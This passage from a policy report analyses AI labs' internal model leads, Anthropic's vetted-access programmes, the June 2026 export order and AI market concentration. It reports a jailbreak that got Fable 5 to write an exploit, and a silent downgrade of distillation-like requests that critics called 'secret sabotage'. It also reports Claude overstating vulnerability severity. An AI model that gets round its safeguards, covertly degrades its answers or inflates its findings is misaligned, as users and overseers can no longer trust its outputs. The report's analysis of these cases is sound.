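Computing power complicates all such comparisons. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) compares a 36-hour research run at an AI company, which used 31 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), with the roughly 3 million that a subscriber could get from a $200-a-month plan in the same time. At list prices the run would cost about $1,250. An outsider with that much to spend could buy as many tokens from a public model, so this part of the gap comes from money, not restricted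 access. For the Navier–Stokes proof, however, OpenAI used around 10,000 agents at once, more than nearly any outsider could afford.

### The research feedback loop

A company can widen its lead by using its best model for research. Its staff get a better model before anyone else and finish more research per person. The company then completes its next model sooner, and if its rivals have not sped up as much, that model is further ahead of theirs than the last one was. The public evidence is good for the first steps in this process and weaker for the later ones.

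Staff at the leading companies use AI heavily. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of work by an AI agent) for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 a day of inference, the computing needed to run a trained model, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, which is comparable to a salary.

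Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products by August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This measure is more interesting because leading work requires more than writing code. But Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

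It is harder to tell how much more research gets done. Liberty (2026) points out in *Living One Model Ahead* that 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday does not mean research is 3.1 times as fast. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025. Agents succeeded at more of their tasks in July than in January, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. People still did nearly all the high-level planning.

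The most striking claim about whether successors arrive sooner comes from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Two days after Astra's launch, Sottiaux wrote that the model had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and had raised productivity so much that the team had brought some of its plans forward by six months. The post, quoted in Liberty, is direct testimony that a period of exclusive use was valuable, but it concerns some of a product team's plans, not the date of the next model. Sottiaux also had an obvious reason to praise a product that had just gone on sale.

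METR estimates that Anthropic's overall AI progress is about twice as fast as it used to be. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the part METR attributes to AI amounts to a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Amodei has written that progress has been "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. In its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. This is compatible with METR's estimate, which has a wide range.

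In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd lists other possible reasons for Anthropic's rapid gains. The company had been behind on a broad index of AI capability and may have caught up. Mythos's high price suggests a model about five times as large, so the company may also have made a one-off jump in the computing power used for training. Or models may be learning general skills that help on all agent tasks. Catching up and a single large training run would both produce a burst of progress that soon fades. Todd wrote before METR's estimate, which makes AI assistance a more likely explanation. But that estimate is a judgement and does not rule out the other explanations.

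### How a three-month lead becomes nine

Suppose that a company is three months ahead of a rival and that its research runs 1.5 times as fast. In a year the rival makes 12 months of progress. The leader makes what would have taken the rival 18 months. The lead is now

3 + 18 − 12 = 9 months

measured at the rival's pace. In general, a lead of L months becomes L + (s − 1)t after t months, where s is the leader's speed relative to the rival's. If capability doubles every four months at the rival's pace, the leader's advantage rises from a factor of 1.7 to about 4.8.

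How the lead changes depends on the companies' relative speed, which neither company's own figures measure. If AI makes the leader's research 1.7 times as fast, in line with METR's estimate, and the rival gets a speed-up of 1.4 from public models and its own unreleased ones, the leader is only about 1.2 times as fast as the rival. After a year, its three-month lead would grow to roughly five and a half months. If both companies speed up equally, the lead stays at three months, but the gap in capability can still widen. When the doubling time falls from four months to two, the capability gap for a three-month lead grows from a factor of 1.7 to 2.8.

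The example also assumes that the leader's relative speed stays the same all year. In a true feedback loop, it would rise as the lead grew, because the gap between the leader's models and its rival's would widen. Liberty says the key question is "whether that private lead compounds faster than it diffuses", meaning whether using the model extends the company's lead faster than rivals reduce it.

### What shrinks the lead

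Slow experiments limit how much a better model can speed up research. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes on coding and analysis, and the other half on waiting for experiments and training runs. Agents that make the first half three times as fast cut the total time to 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 of what it was, so research runs 1.5 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would only double the speed. If waiting takes up three-quarters of the time, agents that are three times as fast make research only 1.2 times as fast. OpenAI warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

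Computing power is a related limit, since a researcher with more ideas still needs chips to test them. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers quickly took up most of the spare capacity for other models, and total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed barely changed, which suggests that chips are scarce. A rival with more chips might therefore make up for having a weaker model. The episode also shows that a company does not always get the full benefit of its best system, because security precautions can make it harder to use.

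Ideas also spread between companies. For example, the timeline in Alpöge's announcement of the Riemann proof begins with a mathematical result from OpenAI on 6 October and ends with the proof on 16 November, so Anthropic built on its competitor's announcement in less than six weeks. Rivals can also hire each other's staff, learn from a public demonstration that something is possible, or distil a model once it is on sale. Companies that publish open-weight models are among those that catch up in these ways, with a lag of some months.

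When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April, its researcher Logan Graham predicted that other companies would release models with similar capabilities in six to 18 months. OpenAI launched Astra just under five months later and said the model had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The companies use different tests, so this does not prove that Astra matched Mythos at hacking. If it did, it arrived sooner than Graham had forecast.

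The table applies these limits to the three-month lead, using invented figures. The third column shows how much of the lead the rival recovers each month by copying.

| Case | Leader's relative speed | Recovered by copying each month | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1.5 | None | 9 months |
| Slower experiments | 1.2 | None | 5.4 months |
| Copying | 1.5 | A quarter of a month | 6 months |
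| Slower experiments and copying | 1.2 | A quarter of a month | 2.4 months |

In the last case, AI still makes the leader's research faster than the rival's, but the lead shrinks. Evidence that AI speeds up a company's research therefore does not by itself show that the company's lead is growing.

### What company figures cannot establish

Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to measure and what to publish. OpenAI announced in September that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) observed that the company had set and defined the goal, taken the measurements and graded itself. The figures are more useful because OpenAI published its methods and called the measurements preliminary, but they are still not independent.

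Employee surveys are not much better as evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about model use. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and earlier METR research finding that people answer such surveys unreliably. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, which means that company reports can understate the feedback loop as well as exaggerate it.

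Even perfect figures of this kind would not measure a company's lead over its rivals, because they compare the company only with its own past. A company whose research had doubled in speed could still be falling behind. Measuring the lead would require the same figures from several companies and tests of their internal models on common tasks. METR's study of Anthropic is a start, but it covers one company and the published version is heavily redacted.

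### Is the lag only weeks or months?

A sceptic can accept all these figures and still think the gap is modest. OpenAI held GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. Mythos went from vetted partners to the public in less than three months, and Astra's wait was at least six and a half weeks, according to the public record. On these dates, the lag for a leading model is between several weeks and a few months, and it has not obviously grown. If capability doubles every four months, a lag of one to three months makes internal models 1.2 to 1.7 times as capable as public ones. The gap between competitors' internal models is presumably smaller still. The August figures for Model 2 fit this picture better than the "far more powerful" models that Mills's sources described in November, although the companies may have made considerable progress in between.

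The sceptical view is a reasonable reading of the releases so far, but it covers only models that companies released. A system kept in-house permanently has no release date, so the average lag leaves it out. Release dates also don't reflect abilities that a company holds back at launch, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest hacking skills. The sceptic and Patel disagree mainly about whether such short lags will last once sales matter less to the companies. If companies keep releasing their models within a few months, the public and rival firms regularly get the tools that gave the leader its advantage. If the leader stops, rivals have to catch up without those tools, and copying slows down while the leader's own research speeds up.

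## How vetted access works and who decides on it

Under vetted access, a developer chooses who can use a model instead of selling it to everyone or keeping it in-house. Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to do this with a frontier model. Anthropic chose the first users itself, but by the end of June the US government was helping to decide who could use the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

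### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April with eleven other organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The participants were to use Claude Mythos Preview to search for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker crash a system, break into it or take it over. One example in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It had gone unnoticed for 27 years and could have let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it.

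Partners use Mythos through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and don't receive a copy of the model. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic described the kind of organisation it wanted but didn't explain how it had chosen among the candidates. Open-source maintainers (the people, often volunteers, who look after a project's code) could apply through a separate programme. The company suggested that it might eventually be best for an independent body to run this work.

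Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the public model Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but a tenfold difference suggests that having Mythos rather than the public model helped.

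On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each organisation had to meet the company's security requirements and have code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic had spent several weeks consulting existing partners, the security industry, maintainers and the US government.

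Choosing organisations by reach makes sense when places are scarce, because one patch from a large supplier protects all its customers. A small hospital would not qualify, though it might benefit from a partner's patches. But Anthropic estimated in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, far more than the about 200 organisations given access.

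### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests to Fable and its answers for dangerous content. When a classifier blocks a request, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Mythos has fewer safeguards, so approved users can do security work that Fable refuses.

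Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The margin limits the damage from jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, because a prompt that only just gets past the classifier will usually reach something harmless, such as routine debugging. As a result, programmers and security staff with legitimate requests get the weaker model more often.

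Fable users and Mythos users have an equally capable model for most work. The design therefore limits the gap between internal and external access to a few subjects, which at launch were cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. At first, Fable switched users to Opus 4.8 without telling them if their request resembled an attempt at distillation. AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*), and the company made the switch visible within days.

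In August Anthropic began letting security companies build Mythos into their products. Those companies' customers would receive only a specific result, such as a list of suggested patches. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the greatest risk to users who can steer the model with their own prompts. Customers who receive only a result can't prompt the model, so they can't ask it for an attack. Anthropic's own scanning tool, Claude Security, began to work the same way for business customers.

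On 6 October the company merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given security professionals looser safeguards on weaker models. The new programme has three tiers, and existing Glasswing members moved to the highest. In the table, an exploit is working code that takes advantage of a flaw.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
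|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

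Anthropic kept the two-model design for version 5.2, which it released on 9 November. Fable 5.2 is on general sale, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), all three tiers include Mythos 5.2, and an independent researcher with a paid subscription and a government-issued photo ID can apply for the lowest. In April, only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos. A user's tier now matters more than the name of the model. For example, someone with Defense Access can use Mythos but doesn't have permission to write exploits with it.

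### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI began with identity checks on a wide range of users, while Anthropic began with a short list of partners. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, introduced in February 2026, individual security workers could verify their identity online and companies could request access for a whole team. The restricted version of GPT-5.4 followed in April. In June OpenAI announced Project Daybreak, in which it works with partners to patch widely used software. Anthropic's Defense Access now works much like OpenAI's identity checks, and OpenAI has moved towards narrower access for its strongest model, Astra, by reserving the model's most advanced hacking skills for trusted testers.

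OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) described a special access programme for life-science research. Approved customers get a model that refuses fewer questions on subjects with both beneficial and harmful uses, but it still refuses to help with weapons. Anthropic treats biology separately from cybersecurity, so approval under its Cyber Verification Program leaves the biology safeguards in place.

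Vetting also serves different purposes in cybersecurity and biology. Early access to a hacking model lets a software company remove a flaw before criminals find it. Human vulnerability to a disease can't be fixed as quickly, so vetted access in biology mostly lets legitimate research continue while the restrictions are in force.

### The export-control order of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for testing advanced models. Developers could offer a model to the government for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable, the government used compulsory powers instead.

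The US government acted on a report from Amazon, a Glasswing partner. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

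In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt essentially all new releases. Its later tests showed that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report, and that even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic had shared the report with her. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from Anthropic or people it consulted, and the government may have had concerns it did not disclose.

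On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore the model for some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable, the version built for the public with more safeguards, remained unavailable for the next few days. This was consistent with the government's apparent worry that Fable's safeguards might fail with unvetted users.

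OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6, which the government had requested, also began on 26 June. The company called it a short-term step towards broader availability. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes Altman as writing that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The request was not an order, but OpenAI had just seen the US restrict Anthropic's models.

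The department withdrew its order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Sobhan reports that, in return, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but blocked more harmless coding requests too. Lutnick announced that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), although the executive order had created only a voluntary process.

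### The legal instrument

Export controls usually rely on published lists of goods, software and technology that companies need a licence to export. The Commerce Department can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for particular exports, without first changing the published rules. Anthropic had no licence, so the requirement amounted to a ban. The requirement also applied inside the United States, because the rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

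The Commerce Department relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under the Export Administration Regulations, it can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

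The law firm found several parts of the order new. An earlier rule had covered model weights, but the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that letting customers use software over the internet is not an export if they do not receive the technology or source code. Fable's customers used it this way, without receiving the weights. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence refers to specific countries, but the order applied to foreign nationals from all countries.

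Mayer Brown thought the risk had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Withdrawing the order did not settle whether the department had this authority, so companies have to plan for a possible new order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to find every internal tool that might send requests to a controlled model.

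### Who decided, and could anyone appeal?

The table lists the main access decisions of 2026. "None known" means that neither the company nor the government appears to have announced any.

| Decision | Who made it | Published criteria | Options for those excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners, April | Anthropic | A general description | None known |
| Glasswing expansion, June | Anthropic, after consulting partners and the US government | Potential harm from an attack; security requirements without details | None known |
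| Order of 12 June | Commerce Department | None | Anthropic could seek a licence; a customer sued |
| Partial return of Mythos 5, 26 June | Commerce Department | "Trusted partners" | None known |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June | OpenAI, with government approval of each customer | None known | None known |
| Defense and Red Team Access, October | Anthropic | Detailed | Reapply after seven days |
| Specialized Access, October | Anthropic, with the US government | Security controls, authority to test, and need | Reapply after seven days |

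The October rules are clear enough that an applicant can predict roughly whether it will get in, which was impossible in April. For example, a firm that tests other companies' security can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify by showing that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work.

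Reapplying helps an applicant who forgot a document, but does little for one who thinks Anthropic misjudged the evidence, because the same company decides again. Anthropic also says that it may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it mentions no outside body that could review such a decision. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, so a foreign bank or electric utility that needs this tier depends on the US government as well as on Anthropic.

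Partners also make some decisions. A company with access decides which of its employees can use the model, within the limits of its tier, and a security firm that builds a product on Mythos can choose its customers once Anthropic has approved the product. Amazon had no formal say over Fable, but its report led to the shutdown of the model, which competed for customers with Amazon's own. There is no public evidence that competition motivated the report, and companies should report security problems. But if a competitor's complaint can take a product off the market within days, the process needs clear rules about evidence.

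Many people in the industry wanted such rules, even if they disagreed about how strict they should be. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process.

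### A head start for defenders

The case for vetted access in cybersecurity is that it gives defenders a head start. AI models will soon make it easy for almost anyone to find and exploit flaws in software. A flaw is useful to an attacker only until the people who run the software install a patch. If defenders get the best model first, they can find and fix many of the flaws before attackers have anything comparable. The restriction only has to last long enough for defenders to make these repairs.

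Nobody knows how long the head start will last. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without adequate safeguards. That estimate may have been too optimistic, because Axios reported later that month that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems already level with the best US models on cybersecurity. The government's order also used up part of the head start, since even approved US partners went two weeks without Mythos 5 and foreign partners waited longer.

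In June, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, criticised the whole approach in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). It argues that restriction gains only a little time, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an estimated six to nine months. Meanwhile, a few companies and US agencies get used to deciding who may use powerful AI and what answers they get, a precedent that less well-meaning companies could exploit. The centre also worries that controlling access takes money and political attention away from resilience, meaning faster patching and sturdier systems. It points out that the Trump administration was tightening control of AI models while proposing to cut $700 million from the budget of the main US civilian cybersecurity agency.

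The two positions overlap. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because the model was the first of its kind. Anthropic agrees that finding flaws is no longer the hard part and that the world needs to get better at fixing them. They disagree mainly about whether restricting access helps with those repairs or distracts from them. The record of flaws found and fixed provides some evidence on this question.

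### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In November, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck concluded that Glasswing was "overwhelming" open-source maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports Garrity's figures, which come from Anthropic's public records. By 2 November, the project had produced 37,966 findings in open-source software, and Anthropic had marked only 217 of them as fixed.

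That comes to 0.6%, which is misleading because most of the findings are unchecked candidates, and maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not heard about. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws that it had reported to maintainers in 680 projects, and knew of patches for 629. The dashboard counts any patch that appears after Anthropic sends its report, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*. The lower figure of 217 comes from a separate ledger of individual findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two, thought that VulnCheck's reading was too harsh, and noted that the firm sells vulnerability data.

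| Open-source flaws | Date | Fixed | Total | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, high or critical severity | 22 May | 75 | 530 | 14% |
| Reported to maintainers, all severities | 22 May | 97 | 1,596 | 6% |
| Reported to maintainers, all severities | 2 November | 629 | 5,087 | 12% |
| All findings, using the ledger's count of fixes | 2 November | 217 | 37,966 | 0.6% |

The trend in fixes also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between early September and early November. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the dashboard's September total as 421, which means that the dashboard added 208 fixes in about the same period. The claim that fixes have nearly stopped is therefore probably wrong.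 Garrity had already criticised Anthropic, fairly, for keeping inconsistent records.

Even on Anthropic's more favourable count, repairs are falling behind. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,499 reported flaws without a known patch on 22 May. By 2 November there were 4,458. Maintainers patched 532 between those dates, or about 100 a month. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years, even with no new reports. This estimate may be too high, because maintainers will reject some of the reports and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But four years is far longer than any estimate of the head start.

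Much of the delay comes from checking. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and reviewed only about 6,000. It now also sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them, which is quicker but leaves the checking to the maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Claude also tends to overstate severity. It rated 91.5% of one set of findings as high or critical, while maintainers put only 51.3% in those categories.

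AI can also write patches, but they are often poor. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested the vetted-access versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws. Both models rarely produced a complete fix. Their patches often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or changed how the program behaved. The researchers did not test Mythos, which may do better.

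Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else discovers the flaw independently. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Some of the increase may come from Anthropic tidying its records. But if other researchers are finding the same flaws, attackers can find them too, and the head start on those flaws is over.

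VulnCheck also argues that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence. The number would be low if the programme was unnecessary, but also if it worked, since attackers have fewer chances to use a flaw that defenders find and fix first. To know which explanation is right, we would need to know what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April.

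These figures exclude the fixes partners made to their own software, which were the main purpose of Glasswing. The evidence on those fixes is more encouraging. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its flaws, and a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Companies that own their code and employ engineers can repair it quickly, and the head start seems to have helped them. This evidence is selective, though, because Anthropic and the partners chose what to publish.

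Some repairs did not need a restricted model. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, business customers used it with Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over three times the known number of open-source patches from Glasswing's first seven months. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic attributed the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers.

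The Stimson Center is therefore right that repair needs more attention, but the figures do not show that wider access to Mythos would have helped. More users would have sent more reports to the same overworked volunteers, and some would have been looking for flaws to exploit. Money for maintainers would probably do more. Credits can pay for finding flaws and drafting patches, but not for a volunteer's time to check the results. Anthropic's $4 million in donations is much less than the $100 million in credits for Glasswing and the further $35 million in credits it offered for open-source security in August.

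The Stimson Center also claims that restriction consolidates power. Counting flaws can't test this claim, and the history of access offers mixed evidence. Far more people can use Mythos now than in April, the opposite of what the Stimson Center feared. But Anthropic still sets the conditions of access, though it now shares that power with the US government for the highest tier.

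## How exclusive access affects competition between firms

A developer that decides who can use a model also decides which companies can build products on it. This gives the developer a great deal of power over those companies only if no competitor sells an equally good model. The cost of building AI models tends to keep the number of suppliers small.

### The economics of selling AI models

AI models are expensive to train and cheap to run, so a developer's cost per customer falls as it gains customers. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Adapting a model to a particular use costs much less. The same model can edit prose, check code and plan holidays, so the developer can also spread the cost of training over many industries.

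Spending on computing power for the leading models had been growing about threefold a year. If sales grow more slowly than that, the market will have room for fewer developers over time, and if they grow faster, it will have room for more. Korinek and Vipra could not say which would happen.

A newcomer also needs chips, and Nvidia had 98% of the market for the type that data centres use, by one estimate from early 2024. It also needs researchers, who prefer to work where the chips are. Established developers can use data from customers' requests to improve their next model, but this advantage is probably modest. Korinek and Vipra don't consider such data the main source of better models, and they cite work by Gans showing that a firm that is behind can gain more from extra data than the leader if the benefits of data diminish quickly enough. A developer that keeps a model in-house gives up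 both this data and the sales.

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). You and Bye describe a "compute feedback loop", in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more computing power, which produces better AI. By November, Anthropic's annualised revenue alone had reached $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

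The fixed costs have also grown, to a level few newcomers could fund. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about ten times its annualised revenue. The company made its first operating profit in the second quarter, but *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it returned to a loss in the third, on revenue of $17 billion.

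The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates how businesses divide their spending on model APIs. The table combines its figures for 2025 and 2026, from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026).

| Supplier | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |

Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares. By that measure, concentration rose in a year from the equivalent of about three and a half equal-sized suppliers to about two and a half. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about its estimates, but only a large error could account for an increase of that size.

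Concentration becomes market power when a supplier can raise prices or worsen its terms without losing many customers. Exclusive access could help a developer gain this power in three ways. The developer could enter its customers' markets with a better model than it sells them, give chosen firms early access, or bar customers from using its models to build rivals.

### Entering customers' markets

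Competition between similar models gives developers a strong reason to sell applications as well. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) argues that developers need the profit from applications to pay for their data centres, which brings them into competition with some of their best customers.

Coding tools are the clearest case. Cursor built its product largely on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic then launched a competing tool, Claude Code. Menlo Ventures estimates that annual spending on AI developers' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while spending on other companies' coding tools rose 2.9-fold to $10 billion. By these estimates, the developers' share of the market rose from under a quarter to about 70%.

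However, this success mostly didn't depend on exclusive access, since Cursor could buy the same public models. A developer has a price advantage even when everyone uses the same model, because its customers pay the list price for each request while it pays only for the computing. Martin Alderson's *Figma's woes compound with Claude Design* points out that developers can charge end users much less than a company buying through the API can afford to.

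In April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Design. Figma, which makes design software, dropped out of the launch after learning that the tool would compete with its own product, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic competes with the customers buying its AI models* (2026), summarising reporting by The Information. Shares in Figma and Adobe fell on the news, according to Ramp's *Anthropic launches a Figma competitor, stoking SaaSpocalypse jitters* (2026). Alderson found that Figma's AI tool was running on Sonnet 4.5, while Claude Design used the much better Opus 4.7. Because Opus 4.7 was publicly available, Figma could presumably have paid for it, so cost or slow updating is a likelier explanation for the difference than exclusion.

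The best evidence of an exclusive advantage is still the Codex team's early use of Astra. According to the post quoted in Liberty, it brought some product launches forward from mid-2027 to OpenAI's autumn developer conference. Codex competes with Cursor and other coding tools, whose makers could not buy Astra until September. The head start in development is therefore documented, but the only account of its size comes from OpenAI, and nobody has shown that it won customers.

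In the more extreme version, which is still a prediction, developers would stop selling their best models and use them only to build products. Big Technology, which made the prediction, acknowledged that this would probably wipe out the developers' API revenue.

### Early access for chosen firms

Before GPT-4 went on sale in 2023, OpenAI gave early access to several companies, including the language-learning app Duolingo, the payments company Stripe and the bank Morgan Stanley. Korinek and Vipra argue that early access put these companies ahead of their competitors, and that such arrangements will matter more as businesses come to depend on AI. They don't measure the advantage, and it may have been small, because companies were still working out what to do with GPT-4.

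Whatever their purpose, the restricted releases of 2026 also gave some companies early access. The preview of GPT-5.6 probably ended too soon to affect competition much. Project Glasswing lasted longer, but most of its partners used Mythos to fix their own software, which makes a bank, for example, safer but does not directly win it customers. Security companies, however, are paid to find and fix flaws, so those without access to Mythos had to compete with partners that could use a better tool for the same job.

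Early access could plausibly distort a market, but there is no public evidence that any excluded company lost significant business. In June, when the government was helping to decide who got the newest models, Axios raised a related concern that officials might in effect choose the winners before the rules were clear.

### Bans on building rivals

The big developers' terms of service explicitly restrict competition. Google bars customers from using its AI services to develop competing models, and OpenAI has a similar rule for the outputs of its models. Anthropic's terms are broader. According to Brookings, they bar customers from using its services to "build a competing product or service" without approval. Read literally, this could cover a coding assistant or a legal application as well as a rival model.

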